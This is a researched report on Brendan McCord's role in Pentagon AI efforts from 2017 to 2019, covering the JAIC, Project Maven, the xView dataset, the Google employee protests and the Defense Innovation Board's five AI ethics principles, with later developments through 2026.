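# Brendan McCord on military AI, ethics and autonomous weapons, 2017–2019

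## McCord's posts and projects at the Pentagon

Brendan McCord is a US technology entrepreneur who worked on artificial intelligence for the Department of Defense (DoD) in the late 2010s. He was head of machine learning at the department's Silicon Valley office, helped write its first AI strategy, and was a founder of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to speed the military's adoption of AI. During and shortly after those jobs, he spoke in public about why the armed forces should adopt AI, which principles should govern it, and how it would help decision-makers. He made only a few such statements, and most of them are easier to understand alongside the projects he was working on.

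McCord served in the navy and worked at startups before joining the Pentagon. According to *Brendan McCord*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he holds degrees from MIT and Harvard Business School and spent more than 600 days underwater as an officer on a fast-attack submarine. He then led deep-learning researchers and engineers at a startup whose investors included Bill Gates and In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves US intelligence agencies. In August 2019 he told Craig Smith, host of the podcast Eye on AI, that the startup had tried to apply AI to public safety, and that he joined the department after hearing Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, speak about AI "three or four years ago".

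McCord's published biographies do not give the month in which he joined. He was in post by early 2018, when his name appeared on a research paper from the office, and was still there that July. In the August 2019 interview, the longest statement of his views, he said he had left "earlier this year". At the time of the interview he worked at Tulco, a holding company that applies machine learning to old-fashioned industries. He was also a special government employee (a part-time or temporary federal adviser), advising the National Security Commission on AI, a body Congress had created.

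### DIUx, the Defense Innovation Board and the JAIC

McCord worked for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, which brings commercial technology into the military. In the Belfer Center's *What’s Next for DoD’s First Start-Up*, the text of a speech at the office, Carter recalled discovering that he was the first secretary of defense to visit Silicon Valley in almost 20 years. DIUx was part of the response to that absence. On 3 August 2018, the deputy secretary of defense signed the Department of Defense's *Redesignation of the Defense Innovation Unit* (2018), which renamed the office the Defense Innovation Unit, or DIU, to mark it as permanent.

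The Defense Innovation Board (DIB) is an advisory committee of outsiders, mostly from industry, universities and nonprofits, that began work in April 2016 under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. One of its first recommendations, in October 2016, was that the department create "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI, according to GovAI's *JAIC*.

Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of such an organization, the JAIC, on 27 June 2018. According to the founding memo, as quoted by the law firm Covington (2018), the center would report to the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and would accelerate, scale and coordinate the military's use of AI. It would also carry out the department's new AI strategy, which had gone to Congress that month. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) added that the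 center was to launch its first "national mission initiatives", large projects in a single mission area, within 90 days and take over Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program.

Fifteen days after the memo, McCord, of DIUx, presented the JAIC to the DIB at DIUx's headquarters in Mountain View, California, according to the department's report, *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board* (Ferdinando, 2018). The board had asked for a similar center two years earlier. McCord went on to advise a commission that involved some of the same people. Schmidt chaired it, and its vice chair was Robert Work, the official who had founded Project Maven.

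The JAIC did not last long under that name. A navy captain who joined it in its final month recalled in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* that it became the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO).

### How Project Maven worked

Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started Maven in April 2017 because military drones were recording far more video than people could watch. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, Maven's director (not the deputy secretary of the same surname), told an audience that analysts were staring at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time (BigDATAwire, 2017). In the founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (Department of Defense, 2017), Work asked for software that would detect and classify objects in drone video and raise alerts, first for the campaign against ISIS. He wanted the team to add it to existing military systems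 in 90-day sprints.

Analysts and engineers first sorted and cleaned old footage, and military staff labeled the objects in it using a contractor's software. Companies then trained neural networks on those labels. Shanahan said in OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018) that Maven gave four startups the same data and got four different algorithms back. Once in service, a network drew a box around each object it found in new video and gave a confidence level for it. Col. Drew Cukor, who ran the team, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that the initial list had 38 classes of object. The analyst looked at the boxes and worked out what they meant. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

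In Maven, software called Minotaur tied drone footage to positions on the ground, which Shanahan told OTH "will allow for targeting and other operational activities". Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon. Both statements can be true, because Maven's software found objects, while people decided what to do about them, which could include planning a strike.

The team sent its first finished product, an algorithm for video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, to the Middle East in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The program, now called Maven Smart System, is used in every US military command, The Wire China reports.

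Google was one of the contractors, and its employees protested after its role came to light in March 2018. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) gives the most detail. Google got the work through another company, ECS Federal, and a Google sales executive put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months. In October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the Air Force data analysts who would use the product and start testing it in June 2018. According to an internal timeline, the initial focus was "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking" of certain classes of objects. Google told Conger and Cameron, who broke the story in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that its technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

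The 2019 interview describes McCord's role in one clause: he "helped manage the Google effort within Project Maven". The CNAS profile describes him as "supporting" the program. It makes sense that someone from DIUx would be involved, since Conger and Cameron reported that the department found its industry partners through DIUx and the DIB. But Maven belonged to the Pentagon's intelligence office, with Shanahan and Cukor in charge. The public evidence shows little more than that McCord knew the program from the inside, and it doesn't show which decisions about Google's work, if any, were his to make.

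### The xView dataset

McCord's part in xView is much better documented, because he is a named author of the paper about it. xView is a public collection of satellite images with the objects in them marked, for training and testing object detectors. DIUx built it with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the US military and intelligence services. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) describe the process in *xView*. McCord is listed last of the eight authors, a position that in this field often goes to whoever supervised the work, but the paper does not specify what each author did.

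The images come from the WorldView-3 satellites at a resolution of 0.3 meters per pixel, so a three-meter object is only ten pixels long. The dataset covers more than 1,400 square kilometers and has over 1 million labeled objects in 60 classes. The team chose cities, coasts, countryside and areas around mines, ports and airfields on several continents, and cut the images into tiles of one square kilometer. Annotators drew a box around every object they could find. When they could not tell a cargo truck from a utility truck, they used the broader label "truck".

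The team checked the labels in three stages. Annotators reviewed one another's work. Supervisors then looked for duplicates, invalid labels and unfinished tiles. Finally, experts, including some of the paper's authors and professional imagery analysts, labeled six tiles from each batch themselves and compared their labels with the annotators'. An annotator's box matched an expert's if the area the two boxes shared was at least half of the area they covered together. The team tolerated more doubtful boxes than missed objects. To pass, a batch needed a precision of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the annotators' boxes matched an expert's, and a recall of 0.95, meaning that the annotators had found 95% of what the experts found.

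Lam and colleagues then trained a standard detector, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, to see how hard the data was. They measured its performance by mean average precision. To calculate this, they ranked the detector's boxes for each class by confidence and plotted precision against recall going down the list. The area under that curve, from 0 to 1, is the class's average precision, and the mean over all classes is the overall score. In the plain version, they cut the images into squares of 300 pixels a side, and the detector scored 0.146. Adding squares of 400 and 500 pixels to the training data raised the score to 0.259, probably in part because small squares cut up large objects. The average construction site covers over 373,000 pixels, and a 300-pixel square holds 90,000. A third version, which also shifted, rotated and blurred the training images, scored 0.155, though it was still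 improving when the team stopped training after seven days.

The averages hide a very wide spread between classes, as these scores from Lam and colleagues show:

| Class | 300-pixel squares only | Several sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger or cargo plane | 0.651 | 0.669 |
| Helicopter | 0.379 | 0.580 |
| Building | 0.472 | 0.553 |
| Small car | 0.361 | 0.408 |
| Cargo truck | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| Pickup truck | 0.001 | 0.008 |
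| Hut or tent | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| All classes | 0.146 | 0.259 |

The detector did well on big objects against plain backgrounds, such as planes on runways, but rarely found tents. C4ISRNET's *Finding a tent in a satellite image is the new needle* (2018) included tents in its list of objects when DIUx and NGA announced a $100,000 contest to improve on the detector. The contest drew over 2,000 submissions. DIU's *xView Challenge Series* puts the best of them more than 200% above the government's baseline, while the University of Adelaide's *2nd place in xVIEW Challenge* (2018) gives 300%. The 300% figure cannot refer to the 0.259 score, because a 300% increase would bring it above 1, the maximum. Somebody probably misreported "three times as good" as "300 percent more".

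Lam and colleagues name civilian uses: finding damaged areas after a disaster, estimating population from buildings, and estimating income from the number of vehicles. Yet DSIAC's *Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) Satellite* (2019) gives the purpose as "national security and disaster response", and the list of classes supports this. It omits tanks, missile launchers and warships but includes helicopters, cargo planes, aircraft hangars, helipads, fuel storage tanks, railway flat cars and several types of truck, and some of the images were taken over ports and airfields. An analyst checking whether an army is moving supplies toward a border counts much the same things as a relief planner checking which roads and airstrips still work. The detector outputs a box and a class name in both cases, and their use depends on who receives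 them. The plainest example is "damaged building", a label that rescuers can use to find people who may be trapped after an earthquake and that military analysts can use to help determine whether a bomb hit its target.

The other two projects McCord listed in the interview were smaller. One aimed to set speed records for training neural networks on public infrastructure. *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018) describes such a record, set by the teaching group fast.ai and Yaroslav Bulatov, a DIU researcher who had also worked on xView. They trained an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million pictures, using 128 processors rented from Amazon for about $40. This approach would appeal to a government office because it could do this kind of work without owning a supercomputer.

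The other project applied "game-solving AI" to a military planning problem. McCord meant software for games like poker, in which no player sees all the cards. He did not name a company, but DIU awarded a firm called Strategy Robot a $10 million contract to adapt poker algorithms to military simulations, as Mönch reported in *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*. This is very likely the same project, though Mönch does not mention McCord.

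### Authorship and the weight of the sources

McCord's biographies differ on how much of the Pentagon's AI policy was his own. Brookings calls him "an author" of the AI strategy and "founder" of the JAIC. The Mercatus Center's later *Brendan McCord* calls him the strategy's "author" and "principal founder" of the department's first applied AI organization. Smith introduced him on Eye on AI as the man who "wrote" the strategy, then asked what it meant to be its architect. McCord replied with a history of military AI research and an outline of the strategy, in the first person plural ("we created a strategy"), but did not describe his own role.

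The evidence better supports calling McCord a founder of the Pentagon's central AI organization than its "principal founder." The DIB proposed such an organization in 2016, Patrick Shanahan signed the order for it, Deasy oversaw it, and Jack Shanahan became its first director, as ITIF's *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan* (2021) notes. The stronger title would need support from a source other than McCord's biographers.

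Even if McCord is credited with writing the strategy, it is weak evidence of what he thought, though it is good evidence of what the Department of Defense was prepared to say in public. In testimony to Congress in March 2019, the department described it as an annex to the National Defense Strategy that recorded "the integrated set of decisions we are making now". The department released a summary in February 2019, but the full text is classified. Because such a document commits an institution, drafters bargain over it, lawyers and senior officials change it, and a sentence can survive because nobody objected to it strongly enough. An author may disagree with parts of the final text, or may have lost the argument for something it leaves out. No drafts have been published, so there is no way to tell which lines McCord wrote, or would have written if the choice had been his alone.

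His own words are better evidence, and the 2019 interview is the strongest of them. It survives as a full transcript, McCord said at the start that these were his personal views, and he was free to criticize his former employer, which he did. But he was also describing his own work after the event. In the July 2018 presentation he spoke as an official promoting a new official center, and the department's news service chose which of his sentences to print. The xView paper describes precisely what he and his colleagues built, but it contains no opinions about war.

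## Why McCord wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI

McCord thought the Pentagon was very good at inventing AI but had hardly begun to use it. He told Eye on AI that for about five decades the department had viewed AI as "a research concern almost entirely". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, had worked on perception, language and planning, and McCord credited its partnerships with universities and companies for personal assistants, near-natural prosthetics and self-driving cars. But he believed that AI had reached an "inflection point" and that the department now had to use it to make better decisions across the whole of national security, keeping pace with the technology as it improved.

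In the July 2018 presentation, McCord said AI could be "an enabling layer across nearly everything". Ferdinando lists his examples: maintaining equipment, perceiving the environment, training and protecting troops, defending networks, running the back office, providing humanitarian aid and responding to disasters. The list does not include weapons. Because AI could change every office's work, it needed an organization to spread it, not just a program office, and this was the JAIC's job. McCord gave the board four themes for the JAIC: turning the technology into decisions and results, building partnerships with companies, universities and allies, attracting talent, and supporting the National Defense Strategy.

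Eight months later, JAIC director Shanahan (2019) used the "enabling layer" sentence almost word for word in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, with much the same list of uses. McCord may have drafted the sentence, or both men may have worked from the same departmental text. It is safer to treat it as the office's pitch than as a personal conviction, although McCord still talked about translating AI into "decisions and impact" after he left.

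Lisa Porter, a senior research official at the department, was more cautious about whether the technology was ready. In a December 2018 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), she agreed that AI could already help to find objects in drone video and threats on networks. But she said it needed enormous amounts of data that people had prepared by hand, could not explain its outputs, and usually did worse on drone or satellite images if it had been trained on pictures from the internet. It was also easy to fool. Researchers at Berkeley had put tape on stop signs, and an AI system mistook them for 45-mile-an-hour speed limit signs.

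McCord knew some of this firsthand. xView was partly meant to remedy the shortage of suitable training images, and its detector found planes fairly well but rarely found tents. Because the technology's readiness depended on the task, there was reason to choose the first projects carefully, and McCord tried to do so in his plan.

### From 600 projects to a common foundation

If the technology was good enough for some tasks, the remaining obstacle was organization. McCord said that much of the insight in the 2018 AI strategy concerned "the art of organization". His main evidence was that the department had more than 600 active AI projects, each with its own way of managing data, developing software, buying things and getting them into the field. Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave Congress a similar count of 592 in April 2018, according to MeriTalk, and said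 that the department needed "to bring some focus to all of that".

With 600 separate projects, teams solve many of the same problems repeatedly. Two teams that need labeled images, for example, must each find the images, arrange for the labeling, and get permission to run the resulting software on a military network. McCord called this complex, slow and costly. He wanted the projects to stay decentralized, rather than be merged or run from Washington, but to build on a common foundation, which Shanahan described as shared data, reusable tools, libraries, standards and cloud services. A heading in the Department of Defense's public summary of the strategy also describes a common foundation "that enables decentralized development and experimentation".

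No single service has much reason to pay for shared tools that the others will use, so the national mission initiatives were meant to produce the first ones. Each would take on one large problem that mattered to several services and leave behind data and software for later projects. McCord contrasted them with "small hobby projects" and said it would be difficult to put the decentralized model in place without a first wave of national initiatives. The JAIC defined component mission initiatives as narrower problems that a single part of the department would handle, with the JAIC's help on funding and data.

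The JAIC's first two initiatives were predictive maintenance and disaster relief. Shanahan told the senators that the maintenance work started with the H-60 helicopter because there was enough data to train on and a clear way to measure the return. According to Defense Daily's *Lead Official Details Mission Of Pentagon’s New AI Center*, McCord told a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia that the disaster relief work would use object recognition and that its initial focus would include personnel recovery. Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, gave the technical reason for choosing disaster relief in FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). Software that finds the edge of a wildfire has to search video and still images of very large areas, and the department could use the same tools elsewhere. Few engineers object to finding wildfires,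 so the choice also suited a department that had just lost Google from Project Maven.

McCord's method for the teams themselves came from Silicon Valley, though he said national security had also used it "when it has mattered". A small team would take on a specific problem, put the shipping date first and work directly with the people who would use the product. It would field something small, improve it, and then scale it until it had changed the whole mission area. Maven had worked in much the same way.

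The JAIC would coordinate every AI project costing more than $15 million a year, but Shanahan told the Senate that it would not control how the services carried out their projects or spent their money. It therefore had to persuade them. Deasy accepted this and said that the JAIC's success would depend on whether it could create common tools that gave other teams a head start. It had very few resources for persuading them. Deasy put the staff at nearly 30 in December 2018, or about one person for every 20 of the projects Griffin had counted, and FedScoop put its funding by February 2019 at less than $90 million.

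### Competition with China

The department also warned, more bluntly, in the strategy's public summary that failure to adopt AI would result in "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", weaker cohesion among allies, less access to markets and so a lower standard of living, and growing challenges to free societies. This is official text, and McCord may or may not have written it. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) presented the passage alongside the department's description of Chinese development of intelligent weapons as "destabilizing".

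The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, observed that the summary depicted the embrace of AI in solely positive terms. That is a little harsh, since the summary also promised leadership in military ethics and AI safety. But the warning addresses only the consequences of waiting. A commander deciding whether to field a system also needs to know the consequences of fielding one that fails.

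Speaking for himself, McCord said he worried less about what China was doing than about what the United States was failing to do, and about "the vacuum between the two". He did think China was dangerous. He said it was using AI to tighten its grip on its own people and to spread illiberal practices abroad, and he called the export of a "surveillance stack" more a seizure of power than a business deal. As an example, he cited then-recent reports that the Chinese company Huawei had helped with spying in Uganda.

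A trip to Southeast Asia with US special operations forces earlier in 2019 seems to have shaped this view. By his account, the United States was giving the Philippines over $100 million in development assistance and over $100 million in military aid, and was helping to fight a branch of ISIS in the jungle there. China gave about $700,000 to families and publicized it so skillfully on social media that it gained a good deal of influence. McCord admired the Pentagon for playing down its own part, but he worried that a military unit on the ground could see only its own piece of such a contest, a problem that a better algorithm for drone video would not have done much to solve.

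McCord divided the national problem into three parts: military and intelligence effectiveness, economic competitiveness, and the future of democracy. He said the largest gaps were in the second and third. This is in slight tension with the case for urgent military adoption, since it makes defense the area where the country was doing best. He said the gap in defense was smaller because defense already had a lot of money, and because the department's recent efforts and the new National Security Commission on AI had put capable people on the problem. He may also have been generous, since he was judging work he had just finished.

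McCord also held views on China that hawks would not have liked. He wanted more Chinese researchers to study in the United States and stay there, called them a "gift of global talent", and said that economic interdependence tends to promote stability. He acknowledged Chinese theft of technology and wanted companies to have a way to warn one another about suspicious applicants. But he regarded much protectionism as irrelevant or misguided, because keeping Chinese students out would do nothing to fix the United States' own failures.

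### What a hundred billion dollars would buy

Smith asked what all this would cost, and McCord urged thinking "on the order of tens of billions, or a hundred billion dollars" over five years. For scale he offered the Manhattan Project, which he put at about $30 billion in today's money. He then gave examples of what the money could do each year:

| Example | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
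| Stipends for computer science graduate students | 1 |
| Tax relief for companies that train workers in AI | about 1 |
| Cloud computing credits for students | 1 |
| Shared test sites for robots, drones and similar systems | 0.1 |
| New computing hardware, such as quantum computers | over 1 |
| Government purchases of ethical and safe AI | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Wage support through the earned income tax credit | 1.5 |
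| A network of universities acting as data brokers | 0.3 |
| Total | about 6.3 |

Over five years that comes to about $32 billion, roughly the cost of one Manhattan Project and a third of the upper figure of $100 billion. McCord called these "just some examples", mentioned other programs without pricing them, and had given a range that began in the tens of billions, so the gap does not show that he got the sums wrong. But the $100 billion was an order-of-magnitude figure, not a costed plan. Some of the smaller numbers are based on per-person costs. The first billion would support 40,000 graduate students at $25,000 each, and the cloud credits would reach 100,000 people at $10,000 each.

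Most of the list is civilian. McCord would have sent the money through bodies such as the Department of Education, the National Science Foundation and the Treasury. He thought the Pentagon had enough money but spent it badly, by continuing to pay for things that technology would soon make useless. He compared this to France subsidizing coal and farming in the 1960s while others raced into space. He guessed that sustainment takes up perhaps 70% of the Air Force's budget, and told listeners to check the figure.

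Defense spending on AI has grown a great deal since 2018. Porter told the House subcommittee that DARPA's main AI campaign that year was worth $2 billion over five years. MeriTalk reports that the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI for fiscal year 2026 alone, about twice the yearly total of everything in the table. The comparison is rough because the request includes uncrewed vehicles as well as software.

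Smith also asked whether one central authority should coordinate the $100 billion. McCord said yes. He would have enlarged an existing agency by several hundred people, perhaps eventually thousands, and had other agencies carry out the spending. This was much stronger coordination than the JAIC ever had. The JAIC, which McCord had just helped to set up, did not control the services' money. He was now recommending that the next center should, though he did not draw the comparison himself.

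### The JAIC and its successors

Tadjdeh reported in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Keeps Branching Out* that, two years after its founding, the JAIC had grown to 30 projects in six areas, including warfighter health and joint warfighting. It also built a version of the shared foundation, a cloud-based development environment called the Joint Common Foundation. According to GovCIO Media's *Acting JAIC Director*, the aim was to build AI that others could reproduce rather than one-off products.

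The best evidence of how this worked in practice is a Brookings case study of GAMECHANGER, a search engine for the department's thousands of pages of rules and policies. Jacqueline Tame, the official who thought of it, had seen counterterrorism planning suffer because nobody could quickly work out which policies applied. She took the idea to Shanahan in late 2018, and he made it a flagship JAIC project. It received between $8 million and $15 million from 2019 to 2024. Shanahan also introduced her to the chief data officer, whose staff had been working on the same problem, which is the kind of connection McCord had hoped a central office would make.

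But the team then ran into the obstacles that a common foundation should have removed. Security rules prevented its members from moving code from an individual computer to a shared network, and they could not get the free software tools they needed. They concluded that the rules would not change in a reasonable time and pushed the JAIC to bring in a contractor, Booz Allen, which built the program on its own systems and then connected it to the government's network. Many of the JAIC's early staff were on loan from other offices, and Brookings also blames turnover among leaders, which eventually left the project without its champion. GAMECHANGER survived, and in June 2026 the JAIC's successor, the CDAO (2026), announced that it was moving the search tool to the department's new AI platform.

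The office overseeing the JAIC and its successor also kept changing. The JAIC began under the chief information officer. In December 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the CDAO created to replace it and had the new office report directly to her. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion", and Shanahan said it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters answered that the move linked laboratory research to the battlefield. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move much more quickly.

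McCord had described decades in which the department left AI to its researchers, so it is strange that seven years after the JAIC opened, its successor reported to the head of research. That matters less than it once did, because the head of research is now also the chief technology officer and has orders to deliver products. Still, each move takes time. When Secretary Pete Hegseth announced another reorganization in January 2026 to fix what a memo called a "tangle of overlapping organizations", Shanahan predicted friction. Mike Groen, who succeeded Shanahan at the JAIC, looked forward to the day "we stop writing org charts and start writing code", as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* reported.

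That day has not come. In November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said existing programs would continue uninterrupted (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The new name follows a presidential order on terminology and does not reflect a technical advance. Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that the office's website now lists only two officials and that spokespeople would not say who runs Maven Smart System, the descendant of Project Maven. An anonymous source told her that several senior posts were empty.

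### The 2026 rules on adoption

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, which has also been called the Department of War since 2025 (Department of War, 2026). McCord had wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, and the strategy sets deadlines for doing so. The department must be able to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and must make this a primary criterion when it buys them. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any non-statutory requirement. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. AI projects will keep or lose their funding largely based on how much they are used and how they affect missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

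Parts of the plan resemble the earlier approach. Seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single accountable leader, are supposed to produce results and also build the data, infrastructure and policies that later projects need, as the national mission initiatives were. Hegseth also wants small teams that put software in users' hands and improve it within days. But the projects now include new ways of fighting with AI and agents that assist with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", instead of helicopter maintenance and wildfires. One heading reads "Competition > Centralized Planning", and Hegseth wants rival teams to drive adoption, whereas McCord had stressed shared foundations. Hegseth also went well beyond the 2018 warning when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

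Adoption has sped up. GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, is a central platform that gives staff access to commercial models. It had over 800,000 users about a month after its launch in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. This is the strongest evidence that a central office can spread AI quickly, although a count of users does not measure how much the platform helped them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that when the 2026 campaign against Iran began, US Central Command relied on Maven Smart System to draw up and rank about 1,000 targets within a day. Maven is better evidence for McCord's method than for the JAIC, because a small team started it in the Pentagon's intelligence office more than a year before the JAIC existed.

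Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has removed barriers to adopting AI without building the capacity to use it. The department missed its own July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a military network can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey no decision-maker reported a time under six months, which makes a 30-day rule hard to keep. The department's capacity for testing is weaker still. In the latest public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but Kane and Chaudhry say the department has no independent way to measure whether the gap has narrowed.

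They want the Pentagon to make fixing its shortages of skilled staff, computing power, usable data and testing a pace-setting project in its own right, under one leader with a budget. In December 2018, when asked what problem the JAIC would run into first, Deasy had already told the House subcommittee that "the thing that will be hitting us over and over again will be data".

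## Ethical principles and the trust of technology companies

McCord's plans for adoption relied on commercial technology companies, but in the spring of 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the work. Google's part in Project Maven had become public in March, and by April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) gives a later count of over 4,000. The signers wanted Pichai to cancel Maven and to enforce a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

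Google had defended Maven by saying that its software only flagged images for people to review. The employees still objected to helping with "military surveillance" and its "potentially lethal outcomes", Common Dreams (2018) reported. Their objection was reasonable, because people could use Maven's results to plan strikes. They also thought Google's reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart from other companies. Peter Asaro, who wrote in support of the employees, asked whether a global company should use its technology to "bolster one country's military dominance".

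Google's managers made matters worse by playing down the contract. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff it was worth "only" $9 million. Internal emails obtained by The Intercept (2018) put its starting value at $15 million and showed that the work was expected to grow to $250 million a year. The $9 million and $15 million figures may cover different periods or parts of the deal, but an employee deciding whether to object would surely have wanted to know about the expected growth.

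Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would finish the contract, which ran into 2019, but would not seek another because of the backlash, according to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018). In a January 2019 column for the Washington Post, David Ignatius wrote that opposition from some of Google's top engineers had mattered most to Pichai. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google's cloud servers continued to support some of the work after Google handed it to another contractor in 2019.

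A former Pentagon official replied to the employees in Just Security's *Google Employees’ Ire Over DoD’s AI Work*. The official argued that if AI could reduce human error in reading intelligence, it might also reduce civilian deaths, and there would be some obligation to use it. The official also thought critics should pay more attention to the broad war powers presidents had held since 2001. The first argument depends on how accurate the software is. The second is less persuasive as a reply to engineers, who have much more control over what they build than over war powers.

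### The July 2018 announcement

On 11 July 2018, less than six weeks after Greene spoke to her staff, McCord presented the JAIC to the Defense Innovation Board (DIB). He announced that the department was asking the board to help develop AI principles for defense "for later this year", together with "multiple stakeholders". He said the department's focus would include "ethics, humanitarian considerations, long-term and short-term AI safety". C4ISRNet, which reported the speech, noted that Google and IBM had already published principles to reassure their employees and the public.

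McCord didn't define short-term or long-term safety in the reported remarks. Short-term safety usually means preventing failures in present systems, such as a detector mistaking one vehicle for another, and long-term safety means keeping much more capable systems under control. The wording was probably not his alone, since in August 2019 he told Eye on AI that nearly the same words were among the clearest statements in the Pentagon's AI strategy.

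McCord linked the military's use of AI to its basic role, "to keep peace, deter war", and to protecting "that set of values that came out of the Enlightenment". The deterrence argument is that a country has less reason to start a war it expects to lose, so if AI makes US forces stronger, an engineer who works on it may help prevent fighting. The values McCord listed in 2019 included freedom, human rights, the rule of law, stable institutions and privacy. On this view, an engineer who cares about these values has a reason to help the armed forces that defend them.

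McCord's argument about deterrence applies better to a future conflict with China than to Maven, whose first task was to support the campaign against ISIS, a war already under way. An engineer could accept the argument and still refuse to help with drone strikes.

### How the board wrote the principles

McCord announced the request to the Defense Innovation Board but did not run the project, and he left the department in 2019 before the board had finished. The supporting document to the board's *AI Principles* lists him, as president of Tulco Labs, among the outsiders the board interviewed. It does not record his advice, and it states that the people listed do not necessarily endorse the result.

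The department formed an internal working group in August 2018, with about 25 organizations and some foreign partners. The board then held closed discussions with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019. It planned a public session with each, but a government shutdown forced it to cancel the first public one. Ignatius described the Harvard meeting as public, which seems to be a mistake. The experts included Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an adviser from the Red Cross's arms unit, and a Google product manager. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinized a draft, and the board tested the principles in a classified exercise.

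All this took 15 months, so the department missed McCord's target of 2018 by a wide margin. The delay allowed a more serious consultation than a few months would have. The board received almost 200 pages of public comments and heard from over 100 experts, according to the shorter main report, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*.

### The five principles

The board recommended that military AI, in and out of combat, should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

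"Responsible" means that people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain answerable for how the department builds and uses AI, and for the results. Before a system enters service, the board assigned this responsibility to the people who set the requirements, design the system, buy it and test it. During fighting, it assigned responsibility to commanders and operators, who must know enough about how the system behaves to make an informed choice. After the fighting, the military can hold its own members to account, and the United States answers for wrongful acts under international law. The board also worried that protecting contractors from lawsuits might encourage them to take more risks.

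"Equitable" means taking deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people. The board avoided the word "fair" because of a Pentagon saying that fights should not be fair. It expected the principle to matter most outside combat. Software that recommends officers for promotion, for example, may learn prejudices from past decisions and repeat them. Amazon had dropped an experimental recruiting tool that learned to favor men from ten years of applications, most of them from men. The board wanted staff to have a way to dispute such a system's decisions about them. But it wanted some bias in targeting, toward enemy combatants and away from civilians.

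For a system to be traceable, technical experts must be able to find out how it was made and how it works. The board suggested a datasheet for each dataset, stating who collected the data, how they labeled it and what it is suitable for. Once the system is in use, logs should record who used it and for what purpose, so that nobody uses it for a job it wasn't built for without others noticing. McCord's xView paper already provided some of what a datasheet would contain, including the source of its satellite images and the checks on their labels.

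A reliable system has an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and the department tests it within that domain throughout its time in service. An accurate statement of the xView detector's domain, for example, would leave out tents. Systems that keep learning are harder to test, because the version in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. Systems that make predictions may be harder still to test if nobody has the right answers to compare the predictions with.

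"Governable" means a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and that a person or an automatic mechanism can disengage it or shut it down if it misbehaves. The board wanted systems in risky settings to detect when they had left their domain of use and either request guidance from a person or stop. To prevent accidental escalation between fast-moving systems, the board suggested a mechanism like stock exchange circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices cross a set threshold.

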